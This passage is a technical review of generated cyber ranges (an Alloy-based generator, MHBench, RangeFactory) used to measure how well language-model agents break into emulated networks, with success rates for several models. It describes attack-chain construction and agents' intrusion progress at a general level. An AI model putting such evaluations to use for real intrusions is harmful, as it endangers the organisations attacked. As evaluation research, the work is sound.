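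Researchers would need equivalent figures from real firewalls and routers to judge subnet generators in the same way. The most useful would be the number of subnets in a company, the share of subnet pairs that can communicate, and the number of machines an intruder can reach from an ordinary workstation. Researchers could then check whether the link densities of 3% to 24% in the NASimJax experiments are realistic. The figures would need to cover many companies, because a range of typical values is more useful for a generator than an exact match to one company.

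Testers can also copy a real network instead of generating one. SpecterOps' *LudusHound* (2025) uses data from an organisation's live Active Directory to recreate it as a test environment, including its misconfigurations. A copy avoids the problem of choosing which statistics to match, at least for the features it covers. But it yields one network instead of thousands, and the organisation is unlikely to want to publish it, since that would expose its weaknesses.

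An organisation could, however, use a private copy of its network to test whether agents score similarly on generated networks. It would fit a generator to the same data, then run about ten different agents on the copy and on 50 generated networks. If the agents ranked in roughly the same order on both, and the result held for several organisations, researchers would have good reason to trust scores on the generated networks. If the order changed, they could compare the attack paths to find out what the generator had left out.

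## Generating 100,000 networks from logical constraints

A generator can rule out absurd networks without data from a real organisation. Its author writes down the conditions every valid network must satisfy, and a program searches for networks that meet them, a method called model finding. Skandylas and Asplund (2026) used this method in *Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* to build a dataset of 100,000 networks for training both human security staff and AI agents.

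Earlier work gave logical constraints a smaller role. *Automating the Generation of Cyber Range Virtual Scenarios with VSDL* (Costa, Russo and Armando, 2020) presents a language for describing the main features of a cyber range and uses a solver to check that some network could satisfy the description. Skandylas and Asplund object that users of such languages still have to design every scenario individually. Their generator produces many networks from one short description.

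### How Alloy finds a network

The search tool is Alloy, which software designers use to explore designs. The user declares which kinds of object exist, how they may connect and which rules they must obey. Anything the rules leave open can vary. Jackson (2019) explains in *Alloy* that the search needs a size limit, such as five objects of each kind. Even then, the tool can't try every case. Five objects have 25 possible links, counting both directions and links from an object to itself, which makes about 34 million patterns. Alloy turns each possible link into a yes-or-no variable and passes the rules to a satisfiability solver, a program that finds values satisfying every rule or shows that none exist. To list more networks, Alloy searches again and excludes the solutions it has already found.

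Skandylas and Asplund build networks from routers and subsystems. A subsystem is a small group of machines that work together on their own subnet. Their main example has three:

- The client-server subsystem has a web server, a database and office machines with browsers.
- The microservices subsystem runs an application as several small services that call one another.
- The login subsystem checks users with OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access.

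The example is a collapsed-core network, in which one layer of equipment both connects the subnets and forms the backbone. Its seven-line description requires login, microservices and client-server subsystems. The login subsystem must connect directly to the other two, and traffic may pass between those two. Alloy combines this description with general rules, such as requiring at least two routers in this kind of network and at least one subsystem per router. Four topologies satisfy these constraints, one in which each subsystem has its own router and three in which two subsystems share a router.

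The published rules link every router directly to every other, so topologies differ only in which subsystems share a router. This is because the rules link two routers if one serves a subsystem that requires a subsystem on the other, and they treat any two types of subsystem in the same network as requiring each other. NASimJax, by contrast, generates random links between subnets that have no particular role.

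### Software and flaws

Alloy fills in each subsystem in a similar way. In the client-server subsystem, the web server runs Apache or Tomcat, the database is PostgreSQL or MariaDB, and the office machines use Firefox or Chromium. The office machines can connect to the web server, which can connect to the database. A separate step then adds the flaws. An attacker might enter through a flaw in Apache and then become administrator through a flaw in sudo, a Linux tool for running commands with another user's rights. The attacker could also move from the web server to the database and copy its contents.

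These machines have jobs that fit together, unlike NASimJax's randomly configured hosts. But the three types of subsystem use only 18 programs and interfaces in total. Sixteen of these have exactly one flaw each, and the other two, both browsers, have none. Every copy of Apache has the same flaw, so there are no patched web servers. An agent trained on these networks could learn that anything except a browser is worth attacking, which would make it perform badly among the decoy hosts of the Fudan ranges.

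The number of possible networks is nevertheless very large:

| Subsystems | Topologies | Networks | Networks per topology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27 | 15,552 | 576 |
| 6 | 88 | 50,668 | 576 |
| 7 | 177 | 101,952 | 576 |
| 10 | 3,392 | 1,953,792 | 576 |
| 12 | 19,974 | 11,505,024 | 576 |

I calculated the last column by division and rounded to whole numbers. The ratio barely changes with network size. If each subsystem's software varied independently, every added subsystem would raise the ratio. The nearly constant ratio suggests that all subsystems of one type in a network have the same contents. A network with four client-server subsystems would then contain the same setup four times, and an agent that had broken into one could repeat the attack on the other three.

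Skandylas and Asplund don't report which settings produced their dataset, which they promised to release once the paper was accepted. Seven subsystems would be enough to produce 100,000 networks. If the dataset came from that setting, its networks would have at most 177 distinct topologies.

Some of the topologies are probably duplicates. Swapping the names of two routers gives a solution that looks new but describes the same network. Alloy adds conditions to skip such repeats, but *CRNs Exposed* (2019), which used Alloy to explore chemical reaction networks, explains that removing all of them this way is impractical because thorough conditions slow the solver. If topologies differ only in which subsystems share a router, five subsystems of three types allow at most 25 topologies and six allow at most 65. The published counts are higher, at 27 and 88.

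### Placing locks and keys

Once it has a network, the generator adds obstacles with a method borrowed from video games. A lock blocks part of the network until the agent has the matching key, such as a password. To place a lock, the program picks a router at random and puts the lock between that router and a random selection of its links. It then places the keys:

1. It temporarily removes all the locks, which usually splits the network into separate pieces.
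2. It picks one piece at random as the open area and chooses a subsystem there as the agent's starting point.
3. It picks a lock on the edge of the open area and puts the key in a random subsystem inside that area.
4. It adds the pieces behind the lock to the open area, then returns to step 3 for the next lock.

In Skandylas and Asplund's example, three routers, called left, right and bottom, each serve one subsystem and link directly to one another. A lock separates the bottom router from the other two, so removing the locked connections would leave the left and right routers in one piece and the bottom router in another. The agent starts in the left subsystem and the key is in the right one. To reach the goal in the bottom subsystem, the agent has to collect the key and open the lock. The program tends to put goals in subsystems that contain neither a key nor the starting point. If it had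 picked the bottom piece for the start, the key would have been in the same subsystem as the agent, since that piece has only one.

This order of placement ensures that the agent can reach each key before needing it. The first key goes somewhere in the open area, which has no locks inside it, so the agent can collect the key without passing the first lock. Opening that lock gives access to the pieces behind it, which have no locks inside them either, so the agent can reach all of the enlarged area. The same reasoning applies to the next key. Two locks can never hide each other's keys, because one of the keys was already within reach when the program placed the other.

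The argument holds only if there are as many keys as locks and each round picks a lock that doesn't have a key yet. The published steps enforce neither condition, though a program easily could. They also treat every unlocked link as open in both directions. If the author adds a firewall rule that blocks one of those links, a key may be out of reach even though the program counted it as reachable.

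A lock can also leave the whole network reachable. If the lock in the example covered only the link between the bottom and left routers, the agent could go through the right router instead. The bottom router has three links, including the one to its own subsystem, so a lock can cover seven combinations of links, two of which leave the whole network reachable. The number of locks therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much work an agent has to do.

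### Ordering the tasks inside a subsystem

To get the key in a subsystem, the agent must reach the subsystem and break into the machine that holds the key. The generator therefore describes each attack step as a task that requires some capabilities and provides others. To find every capability an attacker could obtain in the subsystem, it starts with none, completes every task whose requirements it can meet, and adds the capabilities gained, repeating this until no further task is possible. It then picks one of these capabilities at random and requires it for getting the key or the goal.

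Skandylas and Asplund give an example with these tasks:

| Task | Requires | Provides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | a connection to machine A |
| 2 | a connection to machine A | an ordinary user's access to A |
| 3 | access to A | the goal |
| 4 | access to A | a connection to machine B |
| 5 | a connection to B | leaked information from B |
| 6 | the leaked information | the key |

The agent has to do tasks 1 and 2 first. It can then take the goal immediately with task 3 or do tasks 4, 5 and 6 to get the key. This arrangement is a partial order because it fixes the order of some tasks but not others.

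This generator chooses a goal the attacker can already reach, so it can leave some machines secure without making the network unsolvable. NASimJax instead adds flaws to make a goal reachable.

Skandylas and Asplund measure difficulty as the average number of tasks needed to achieve every goal, which they can adjust by changing the size of the network and the number of locks and goals. This measures the length of an attack, but one unreliable exploit may stop an agent that could easily complete ten simple tasks. They did not run any agents to test whether longer attacks were harder.

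### Generation time

Generating 25 networks took 46 seconds, and generating 125 took 1,000 seconds. Alloy took a total of about 2.6 seconds at either size to find the topologies and fill in the subsystems. Nearly all the rest went to placing the locks, keys and goals across each network, which took 39 seconds for 25 networks and 972 seconds for 125. This step therefore took about 25 times as long for five times as many networks.

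At that rate, producing 100,000 networks in one run would take about 20 years. Producing them in batches of 25 would take just over two days, if each batch produced different networks. Placing a lock in one network shouldn't depend on how many others the program is generating, so the steep growth in running time is probably a fault in the software rather than a limit of the method.

### Measuring variety

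To test whether the networks differ in structure, Skandylas and Asplund used a method that Berlingerio, Koutra and colleagues (2012) introduced in *NetSimile*. The method computes seven numbers for each node, such as how many neighbours it has and how many of those neighbours connect to one another. It summarises each number across all nodes with five statistics, including the mean and the median. Every network, whatever its size, therefore has a signature of 35 numbers.

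Skandylas and Asplund computed signatures for 100 networks and reduced each to two coordinates with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of numbers that vary most. The two coordinates captured over 95% of the variation. The networks spread out across the resulting plot, and the researchers concluded that their structures were highly varied.

The plot shows that the networks are not all the same, but it has no scale for judging how different they are. A hundred very similar networks can fill a plot if the axes cover a small enough range. The researchers argue that their networks vary more than those from CyExec*, an earlier generator that rearranges ready-made pieces of scenarios, but they did not put both sets on the same plot. The graphs they compared also have nodes for every machine, program and flaw, so the routers make up only a small part of each signature. Because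 the seven numbers describe each node's immediate surroundings, they don't measure the length of an attack path.

The test of contents has similar limits. For another 100 networks, the researchers listed the programs and flaws in each, grouped similar networks together and displayed the result as a coloured grid. They again concluded that variety was high but gave no figure. Each flaw always comes with its program, so listing both adds little information.

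Neither test used a real company's network. Berlingerio and colleagues plotted more than 30 real networks alongside artificial ones, and several kinds of network formed recognisable groups. Adding a few real enterprise networks to the plot of generated ones would have shown whether the two are structurally similar, but not whether they have similar attack paths.

### From a generated network to virtual machines

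The networks can run in a simulator, where an attacker and a defender take turns and each action uses part of a budget. Skandylas and Asplund also wrote software that deploys them with libvirt, an open-source toolkit for managing virtual machines. The software creates a network for each subsystem, a virtual machine for each computer and a firewall machine for each router. Scripts install the programs and set up the flaws. Keys become real passwords, access tokens or SSH keys, which are files that let a user log in remotely. Goals become flags hidden in places such as files and databases. Firewall rules and login checks act as the locks, so locks have no machines of their own.

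Someone has to write those scripts. The researchers estimate that adding a vulnerable program takes one line of specification for the program and one for each flaw, but this excludes writing the installation script and finding an exploit. Jiang and colleagues also object that an expert has to specify in advance what an attacker needs to exploit each new flaw and what the attacker gains. As with NASimEmu, people do this work once per program.

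In the simulator, the placement of keys and goals is meant to guarantee a solution. On virtual machines, Skandylas and Asplund also assume that every flaw has a working exploit and that no exploit has harmful side effects, such as crashing a machine or cutting a connection. The second assumption matters because the task calculation treats every capability the attacker gains as permanent, but if an exploit crashes the web server, the attacker may lose the only route to the database.

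Skandylas and Asplund report no attack on a deployed network, so they have not tested either assumption. Such assumptions may not usually hold, since Jiang and colleagues could complete the attack on only 62.4% of the networks their own system had planned and deployed. Skandylas and Asplund already had a suitable attacker. Their 2024 paper, *Automated Penetration Testing*, presented ADAPT, a program that broke into two deliberately vulnerable practice systems and a virtual network used to train penetration testers. Running it on a few dozen deployed instances would have given a first estimate of how many of the 100,000 networks can be solved.

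## MHBench: thirty generated networks beside ten designed by hand

Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, went further than Skandylas and Asplund by attacking generated networks of running virtual machines. One of the researchers worked at Anthropic and the rest at Carnegie Mellon University. To evaluate Incalmo, a system that helps language models attack networks, they built MHBench, a test set of 40 emulated networks with 22 to 50 hosts each. A program generated 30 of the networks and people designed the other ten. The same agents attacked both kinds under the same rules.

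The virtual machines run on OpenStack, open-source software for operating a private cloud. Scripts set up each network from its description.

### How the generator works

The generator is meant to produce small enterprises. It works in this order:

1. It draws two to four subnets and makes one of them external, meaning that the attacker can reach it from outside.
2. It links the subnets at random. Every link is two-way and lets all traffic through.
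3. It puts 7 to 15 hosts in each subnet.
4. It assigns goals to 30% of the hosts outside the external subnet. A goal is either a data file to steal or a host on which to gain root (administrator) rights.
5. It plans an attack path from the attacker to each goal. For each move between machines, it randomly picks a flaw, such as a vulnerable web server, or a misconfiguration, such as a password stored in plain text. Where the path requires higher rights, it picks a flaw that provides them.
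6. A checker confirms that every goal has a valid path.

Singer and colleagues name each generated network after its size. N4-H41-G7 has four subnets, 41 hosts and seven goals. The external subnet can hold at most 15 hosts, so the three internal subnets have at least 26 between them. If the generator rounds down, 26 internal hosts give seven goals and 27 give eight. The external subnet must then have exactly 15 hosts, and the internal subnets share 26, for example as 7, 9 and 10.

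The name doesn't show how the subnets are linked, so suppose that the external subnet connects to subnets A and B, and that B connects to C. Suppose also that A and B have two goals each and C has three. To reach a goal in A or B, the agent has to break into an external host and then the goal itself. To reach a goal in C, it also has to break into a host in B. The paths to all seven goals include 8 of the 41 hosts if they share as many machines as possible, and 17 if they share none.

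The published steps add flaws only along these paths, so at least 24 hosts in this example would have nothing to exploit. An agent has to recognise such hosts and move on. NASimJax's test networks had almost none of them, and in Skandylas and Asplund's networks every program except the browsers has a flaw.

The topologies vary much less. If every subnet is reachable and the internal ones are interchangeable, there is one way to link two subnets, three ways to link three and eleven ways to link four. That makes 15 patterns, so some of the 30 networks must share one. NASimJax's smallest networks allow at least nine million patterns. Firewalls between subnets pass either all traffic or none, as in NASimEmu.

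### The ten hand-designed networks

One hand-designed network imitates the part of Equifax's network that attackers went through in 2017, with two web servers and 48 databases. Another draws on the Colonial Pipeline attack and has 15 hosts that control industrial equipment. Enterprise A and Enterprise B are tree-shaped company networks with web servers, employees' machines and databases.

The remaining six are variations on three simple shapes from earlier research. In a chain, each host holds the login for another host. In a star, all the hosts are on one network and have flaws that an attacker can exploit remotely. In a dumbbell, each of 15 web servers holds the login for a different database.

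The two parts of MHBench therefore differ in much more than who chose the links:

| | Hand-designed | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 10 | 30 |
| Links between subnets | follow a breach report or a chosen shape | random |
| Host roles | mostly web servers, employees' machines and databases | none specified |
| Type of goal | data in 9, control of hosts in 1 | control of hosts in 29, data in 1 |
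| Goals per network | 9 to 48 | 2 to about 13 |
| Where goals can be | anywhere | internal subnets only |

Singer and colleagues count ten networks with data goals in total, and subtracting the hand-designed ones gives the goal types in the generated column. The upper limit of 13 comes from applying the 30% rule to the largest network size.

### Results with Claude Sonnet 4

The main experiment compared two systems that used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. The baseline gave the model a command line and a prompt the researchers had written with a security expert. The other system, Incalmo, had the model choose from five high-level tasks, such as scanning a network, and conventional software carried them out. Each system had five trials of up to 75 minutes on every network, and nobody defended the networks.

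| Result over five trials | Incalmo | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| At least one goal in at least one trial | 37 of 40 networks | 3 of 40 |
| At least one goal in every trial | 28 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| At least half of the goals, all trials combined | 21 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Every goal, all trials combined | 9 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The headline figure of 37 comes from a generous measure. A system with a one-in-five chance of reaching a goal on each attempt would still pass on about two thirds of the networks. Incalmo would also have done well on a stricter measure, because it reached a goal in every trial on 28 networks. But it seldom reached every goal on a network. Singer and colleagues report that in some trials the model reached one goal and stopped, even though Incalmo could have given it further paths to try.

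The large gap between the columns comes mostly from the software around the model. In a separate test on ten networks, small models with Incalmo reached a goal on nine, while larger models with the baseline did so on two. When the researchers replaced the five high-level tasks with 19 low-level ones, none of ten models reached a goal on any network. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from its MHBench score without a description of the tools it had.

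### Do the generated networks give different scores?

The ten networks in that separate test were probably the whole hand-designed set, since every one that Singer and colleagues name is hand-designed. The test therefore gives a rough idea of how the scores divide between hand-designed and generated networks. With Incalmo, no model reached a goal on more than nine of the ten, so at least one of the three failures with Claude Sonnet 4 was on a hand-designed network. The baseline with the same model succeeded on two of the ten, the Equifax network and a chain, so its third success must have been on a generated network.

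| | Hand-designed | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Incalmo | 7 to 9 of 10 | 28 to 30 of 30 |
| Baseline | 2 of 10 | 1 of 30 |

The generated networks look slightly easier for Incalmo and harder for the baseline, but the numbers are too small to establish either difference. If the type of network made no difference, at least one of Incalmo's three failures would fall among the ten hand-designed networks about 59% of the time. All three would fall there only about 1% of the time, so the strength of the evidence depends on the exact split. For the baseline, two or more of its three successes would fall in the hand-designed set by chance about 15% of the time.

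Even a clear difference in results would be hard to attribute to procedural generation. In the chain where the baseline succeeded, every host holds data, so a single break-in can count as success. In a generated network, the agent has to get past the external subnet first. The researchers had also picked this baseline because it did best on the ten hand-designed networks, which tends to inflate its score on them. They did not use the 30 generated networks to make that choice.

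The thirty networks were a useful check on whether Incalmo was overfitted. In June 2025, Anthropic described an earlier round of tests on ten networks and acknowledged that some of Incalmo's tooling "was built specifically with these research scenarios in mind". A system that worked only on those ten would have failed on most of the others, and Incalmo reached a goal on at least 28 of 30. This supports Singer and colleagues' claim that Incalmo can handle topologies it hasn't seen before, within the 15 patterns above. The result is much weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar flaws, because the examples they give of flaws in MHBench, such as an old version of the web software Apache Struts and passwords in plain text, also appear in the Equifax network.

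The attacks also tested whether the networks could be solved by running the exploits, while the checker seems to examine only the planned paths. Incalmo's successes show that at least 28 generated networks had a path that worked on real machines, but not that every path worked. Incalmo took all the goals in nine networks, at most five of them designed by hand whichever model it used, so only between four and nine of the generated networks have a full set of proven paths.

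A fairer comparison would start from one hand-designed network, keep its hosts, flaws and goals, and redraw only the links. Running several agents on the original and 20 redrawn versions would show whether human design makes a difference, but it would be expensive. Singer and colleagues estimated that testing nine systems with ten models on all 40 networks could cost $270,000 and take 937 days, so they ran their more detailed experiments on only ten. Making another network costs very little by comparison, so the cost of running agents limits how many networks a tester can use.

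### Later tests with newer models

Anthropic kept using the ranges to test its own models, without Incalmo. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) reports results on nine networks of 25 to 50 hosts, where the model had only a command line and standard tools. Models had some success on four networks and none on the other five. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five trials on the Equifax network. Schneier on Security's *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes the company's conclusion that barriers to autonomous cyber operations "are rapidly coming down".

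The newest published results come from Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who ran Claude Opus 4.6 on eight MHBench scenarios before adding the defenders described earlier. The model had 60 minutes for each scenario.

| Model, without Incalmo | Date of report | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | June 2025 | 10 | one file from one network |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 10 | at least one goal on 2 |
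| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 9 | some success on 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 8, some of them smaller versions | 67 of 164 flags |

The first three rows show clear progress, but the last row uses a different measure. Claude Opus 4.6 captured every flag in the four smaller scenarios, 8 of 25 in a star topology, and 20 of 30 in Enterprise A. Subtracting these from its total shows that it captured none of the 70 flags in the other two scenarios.

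Its result on Enterprise A depends heavily on the scoring. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted flags on web servers, employees' machines and databases, and the agent captured the first two groups but never reached the database subnet. Singer and colleagues counted only the databases, so the same attack would have scored 67% in the first study and zero in the second.

The missing step was to find a service on a management server that led to the databases. Singer and colleagues describe something similar in Incalmo's three failures, where the model didn't seem to account for the fact that a scan from inside the network can reveal machines hidden from an outside scan. Their example, a database management server, fits Enterprise A.

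All of these later tests appear to have used hand-designed networks or smaller versions of them. So far, one published comparison has used the generated networks, which a program could replace by the hundred. The models that beat AISI's Zero Energy range would probably do far better on MHBench, whose scenarios Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues already considered limited in complexity compared with enterprise or military networks.

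### Reference designs and random links

Singer and colleagues describe the generated topologies as similar to real-world environments, citing a 2008 guide to campus networks from the equipment maker Cisco and an IBM page on tree topologies. They acknowledge that this evidence is limited because companies treat the details of their networks as sensitive and make little public, and they call MHBench a "best effort attempt".

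The reference designs support the hand-designed tree networks better than the generated ones. A tree has only one route between any two subnets, but the generator's published steps don't require this. There are 38 ways to link four named subnets so that all are connected, and 22 contain a loop. If each way is equally likely, 58% of four-subnet networks are not trees. The steps also don't assign roles to hosts. Making 30% of internal machines critical is convenient for scoring but seems high for a company.

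Breach reports have a different weakness, because they trace the attackers' path. The Equifax network in MHBench contains only the web servers that the attackers entered and the databases they stole from, with no employees' machines, so 48 of its 50 hosts hold a goal. An agent that gets past the web servers can hardly pick a wrong target. N4-H41-G7 isn't modeled on a real company, but most of its hosts are probably irrelevant to the attack, which is closer to what an intruder would face.

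Singer and colleagues propose running Incalmo on a wider range of real enterprise networks, possibly private ones. Testing several agents there, instead of only Incalmo, would also show whether MHBench scores predict performance on company networks.

### Plans for held-out networks

Singer and colleagues published the networks and the code, and they expect that model developers may train on them. They doubt that the models they tested had already seen solutions, because earlier systems did so badly. Their reasoning is plausible but not conclusive, since a model could have read about an attack and still failed to carry it out. They want MHBench to keep evolving and to include held-out tests.

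The generator makes such tests easy to produce. Someone could run it with new random choices and keep the new networks private, whereas replacing the Equifax network would require another well-documented breach. The new networks would still contain familiar vulnerabilities, however. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised the vulnerable application in the Equifax network and, as Anthropic reported, recalled the CVE number without looking it up. The new networks would also have the same 15 link patterns and the same proportions of goals.

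Someone also has to keep the held-out networks secret from model developers. Anthropic helped develop the ranges and uses them to assess its own models, so comparisons with other companies' models would be more credible if an independent party held these networks.

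## RangeFactory: 1,148 validated ranges from five network templates

MHBench's users don't know whether an attack path works on running machines until an agent completes it. RangeFactory (Jiang et al., August 2026) tests this while producing each network. A network enters the test set, RangeBench, only if an AI agent has completed the whole attack on it, and 1,148 emulated networks have passed.

RangeFactory starts from existing containers that each run one program with one known flaw. AI systems are adding to the supply of such containers. For example, *CVE-Factory* (2026) presents a system that builds running environments for a collection of 770 vulnerabilities that came with only descriptions. The hard part is combining the containers into a network where breaking into one machine lets the attacker break into the next.

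### What each flaw requires and provides

Before combining containers, RangeFactory has an AI agent attack each one separately, using public material on how to reproduce the flaw. A hidden check confirms the result, so the agent can't pass by just claiming to have broken in. The agent then writes a guide to the attack that lists the conditions the attack depends on, such as whether the target has to open a connection back to the attacker.

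Another agent then uses the access to test what an attacker could do. Six capabilities matter for combining flaws: running commands, reading files, writing files, opening connections from the machine, obtaining a stored password, and logging in with one. A capability counts only if a test confirms it, regardless of the flaw's published description.

This process worked for 239 of 257 containers. The other 18 lacked files needed to build them or behaved inconsistently.

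### Filling the slots in a template

RangeFactory's templates follow published network designs. Each template fixes the subnets, the permitted traffic and the background machines, and leaves three slots for vulnerable services. Each slot is in its own tier, and the attacker can reach each tier only from the one before it. The program fills the slots from the outermost tier inwards, recording what the attacker would have gained so far. A service can fill a slot if that record includes everything its exploit needs.

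Suppose the outer slot holds a web server with a flaw that only lets an attacker read files. The attacker must run commands on that server to attack the service in the next tier, so the program rejects the combination. A flaw that lets the attacker run commands would fit, because commands can open connections to the networks attached to the server. The file-reading flaw could still fit a slot where the attacker only has to obtain a stored password for the next machine.

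The program also tracks which account the attacker controls. Running commands from an ordinary account doesn't give access to a password file that only an administrator can read.

This matching rejected most combinations before anyone had to start a machine. Out of 23,789 full or partial combinations, 1,840 became candidates for deployment. RangeFactory then processed each candidate as follows:

1. It started the network as Linux containers and set up the routing and services.
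2. It checked that the machines were running, that the services responded and that each tier could reach the next.
3. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese language model, attacked the network with the guides from the separate attacks. It had up to 300 turns and one hour.
4. A separate program checked whether the agent had achieved a hidden objective on each of the three vulnerable machines, in the right order.
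5. If the attack failed, another agent looked for the cause. If the attacker had simply gone wrong, it got another try with advice. If two exploits conflicted, RangeFactory discarded the network and recorded the conflict so that later combinations could avoid it.

### Networks that run but have no proven attack

Jiang and colleagues tested how much the matching helps by building 200 networks with each of four methods. All the methods used the same templates and vulnerabilities.

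| How the program chose the services | Passed deployment checks | Whole attack worked |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 177 (88.5%) | 8 (4.0%) |
| From descriptions of the flaws and services | 182 (91.0%) | 27 (13.5%) |
| From tested capabilities | 188 (94.0%) | 87 (43.5%) |
| From tested capabilities and other recorded conditions | 190 (95.0%) | 120 (60.0%) |

The deployment checks hardly distinguish the methods. Checking only that the machines ran and could communicate would have let through 177 of the random networks, 169 of which had no proven attack. Descriptions helped a little, but testing what each flaw allows helped the most.

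Even the best method found no working attack for 70 networks that passed the deployment checks. For example, an exploit may work when the agent attacks the container directly but fail when the traffic has to pass through a machine the agent captured earlier, and the records from the separate attacks can't show this.

Leaving such networks in a benchmark would make agents look weaker than they are. If an agent solved 55.7% of the 120 proven networks and none of the other 70, its overall score would be about 35%. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) calls the missing property task validity, meaning that an agent should succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability being tested.

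The same problem affected a benchmark for agents that use online software tools. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) reports that 104 of its 750 test tasks had a reference solution that didn't produce all the required effects. Agents passed 11.8% of those tasks and 55.2% of the others. Anyone who saw only the scores could have mistaken the faulty tasks for difficult ones. Removing them raised every model's score by about six points and left the ranking unchanged. Faulty networks may therefore matter little when comparing models, but they matter more when a government wants to know whether a model can break into a company at all.

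### Yield, cost and remaining human work

The 1,840 candidates consisted of 460 attack chains (sequences of three vulnerabilities), each in networks of four sizes. RangeBench contains 287 of the chains at all four sizes, which gives the 1,148 networks. The four versions of a chain may always have passed or failed together, or the researchers may have dropped a whole chain when one version failed, which would have discarded some working networks.

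Deploying a candidate and attacking it for the first time took 16.2 minutes on average, or about 500 machine-hours for all 1,840. That is 26 minutes for each network that passed, counting the time spent on those that failed. With random combinations, a 4% success rate would have meant deploying about 28,700 networks to get as many that passed, which would have taken about 7,700 machine-hours at the same average time. Running many networks in parallel shortens the wait in either case.

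These figures leave out the work of attacking the 257 containers separately. They also leave out the time people spent choosing the sources and network designs, defining the list of capabilities and writing the programs that check for different kinds of success. Jiang and colleagues did not record those hours, so the total labour saved is unknown. But once the system was in place, nobody had to choose the vulnerabilities for a particular network, set it up or judge whether the attack had worked. NASimEmu also deployed its networks automatically, but with only six services and a single trial attack on virtual machines.

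The researchers also audited 150 of the accepted networks. They estimate that the flaws behaved as they had in isolation in 93% to 99% of accepted networks, and that the records of what the flaws required and provided were correct in 90% to 97%. An accepted network can still contain a mistake, even though an agent has completed an attack on it.

### Many vulnerabilities in few topologies

The four versions of each chain differ only in their background machines, so the benchmark's 1,148 ranges contain 287 different attacks. The chains use 213 vulnerabilities in 113 products, and each vulnerability appears in about four chains.

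The topologies vary much less. The five template families each come in four sizes, so an average of 57 chains share each combination of family and size. In every one, the attacker has to make three break-ins, one after another. The networks have no branching attack paths, Windows domains or cloud accounts. An agent trained on them could learn that the goal is always exactly three break-ins away, which would be a poor guide to a real company's network.

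NASimJax has the opposite imbalance, with highly varied links but few services. RangeFactory could produce many more chains without new software. The 239 usable vulnerabilities allow about 13.5 million ordered sequences of three, and many would remain even if matching and validation rejected nearly all of them. More topologies would require more templates, including some with side branches and paths of different lengths.

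*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the risk that automatically generated ranges will be "structurally correct but substantively limited". End-to-end validation shows that a network has a working attack, but not that it resembles a company's network. A published design is only weak evidence of that resemblance, as it was for MHBench.

### Four models on RangeBench

Jiang and colleagues tested four models without the attack guides: Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. Fortune (2026) described Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the largest open-weight language model available at its release in July. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, also an open-weight model, in June, according to Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026). Jiang and colleagues had also used DeepSeek V4 Pro to validate the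 networks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) presents Luna as the fastest and most cost-efficient of three related models.

None of these models is as strong as those that solved AISI's Zero Energy range in December, so the scores are more useful for learning what makes a generated network difficult than for judging what AI could do at the end of 2026.

Each model attacked each network once at each of three levels of information, with a limit of 300 turns and one hour. At the lowest level, the agent received the entry address and the goal. The middle level added a map of the network. The highest level also included the target services, the CVE IDs of their vulnerabilities, and any passwords needed. The table shows how often each model completed the whole attack.

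| Model | Address and goal | With network map | With services, flaws and passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% |

A map added only two to five percentage points, while information about services and flaws added 17 to 36. This suggests that finding the right weakness was much harder for these agents than finding a way through the network. But a map can't help much when the only path is a straight line. It might help considerably more in a network with several branches and dead ends.

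The third column therefore overstates how well the agents would do as intruders, because a real attacker seldom has a list of the vulnerable machines. The CVE IDs may also have improved these results by helping the models recall how to exploit flaws they had already learned about.

Liu and colleagues used nearly the same three levels of hints in the Fudan ranges. The most detailed hints raised GPT-5.5's score there by about half, whereas Kimi K3's score on RangeBench more than tripled. The difference may come from the obstacles. Every break-in on RangeBench depends on a known flaw, so naming the flaw removes much of the difficulty. In the Fudan ranges, an agent may also have to search a company wiki or get past anti-virus software. The models and scoring differed too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

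### How far the attacks got

Earlier tests had already found that models do worse when an attack involves several machines. In *PACEbench*, for instance, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a score of 0.41 on single vulnerable machines and 0.27 on chains of machines. But the chains could simply have contained harder flaws. RangeBench measures progress within the same attack, because each of the three vulnerable machines has its own objective. These are the results at the highest level of information:

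| Model | Reached first objective | Reached second | Reached third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 64.2% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | about 50% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57.8% | about 45% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.3% | about 31% | 23.5% |

The approximate figures follow from the average progress along the chain that Jiang and colleagues report for each model. They emphasise that 24.5% to 47.0% of the attacks that reached the first objective failed later, and call this a "sustained-compromise gap".

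The entry machine was the hardest step for every model. Once Kimi K3 had reached the first objective, it reached the second 87% of the time, and it went from the second to the third at the same rate. Luna's success rates were about 44% for the entry machine, 70% for the next step and 76% for the last. If every step had been as hard as the entry machine, Kimi K3 would have completed only 40% of the attacks.

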